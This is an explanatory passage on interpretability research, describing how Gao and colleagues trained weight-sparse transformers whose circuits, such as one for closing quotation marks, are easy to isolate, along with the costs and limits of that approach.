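We could train a network so that its parts are easy to find, instead of searching for them once it is finished. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of a language model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed everything the model did not need to perform it.

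One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one signal indicates that there is a quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the place where the text has to end. Here P is the signal for the type of mark, Q is the early part that produces it, and S is the part that chooses the closing mark. Few other connections are involved, so we don't need an autoencoder to find P, Q and S.

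For a model of a given size, setting more of the weights to zero made its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. This trade-off improved in larger models, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their models also needed far more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability.

An ordinary model may not close quotation marks the way this sparse model does, since the restriction on the sparse model's weights may have led to a different solution. Gao and colleagues made an early attempt to connect sparse models to existing ordinary ones, so that a change in one would produce the corresponding change in the other. If this works for larger models, researchers could use the sparse circuit to make predictions about a network that wasn't trained to be divisible, then test them as Lindsey and colleagues tested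 the step through Texas.
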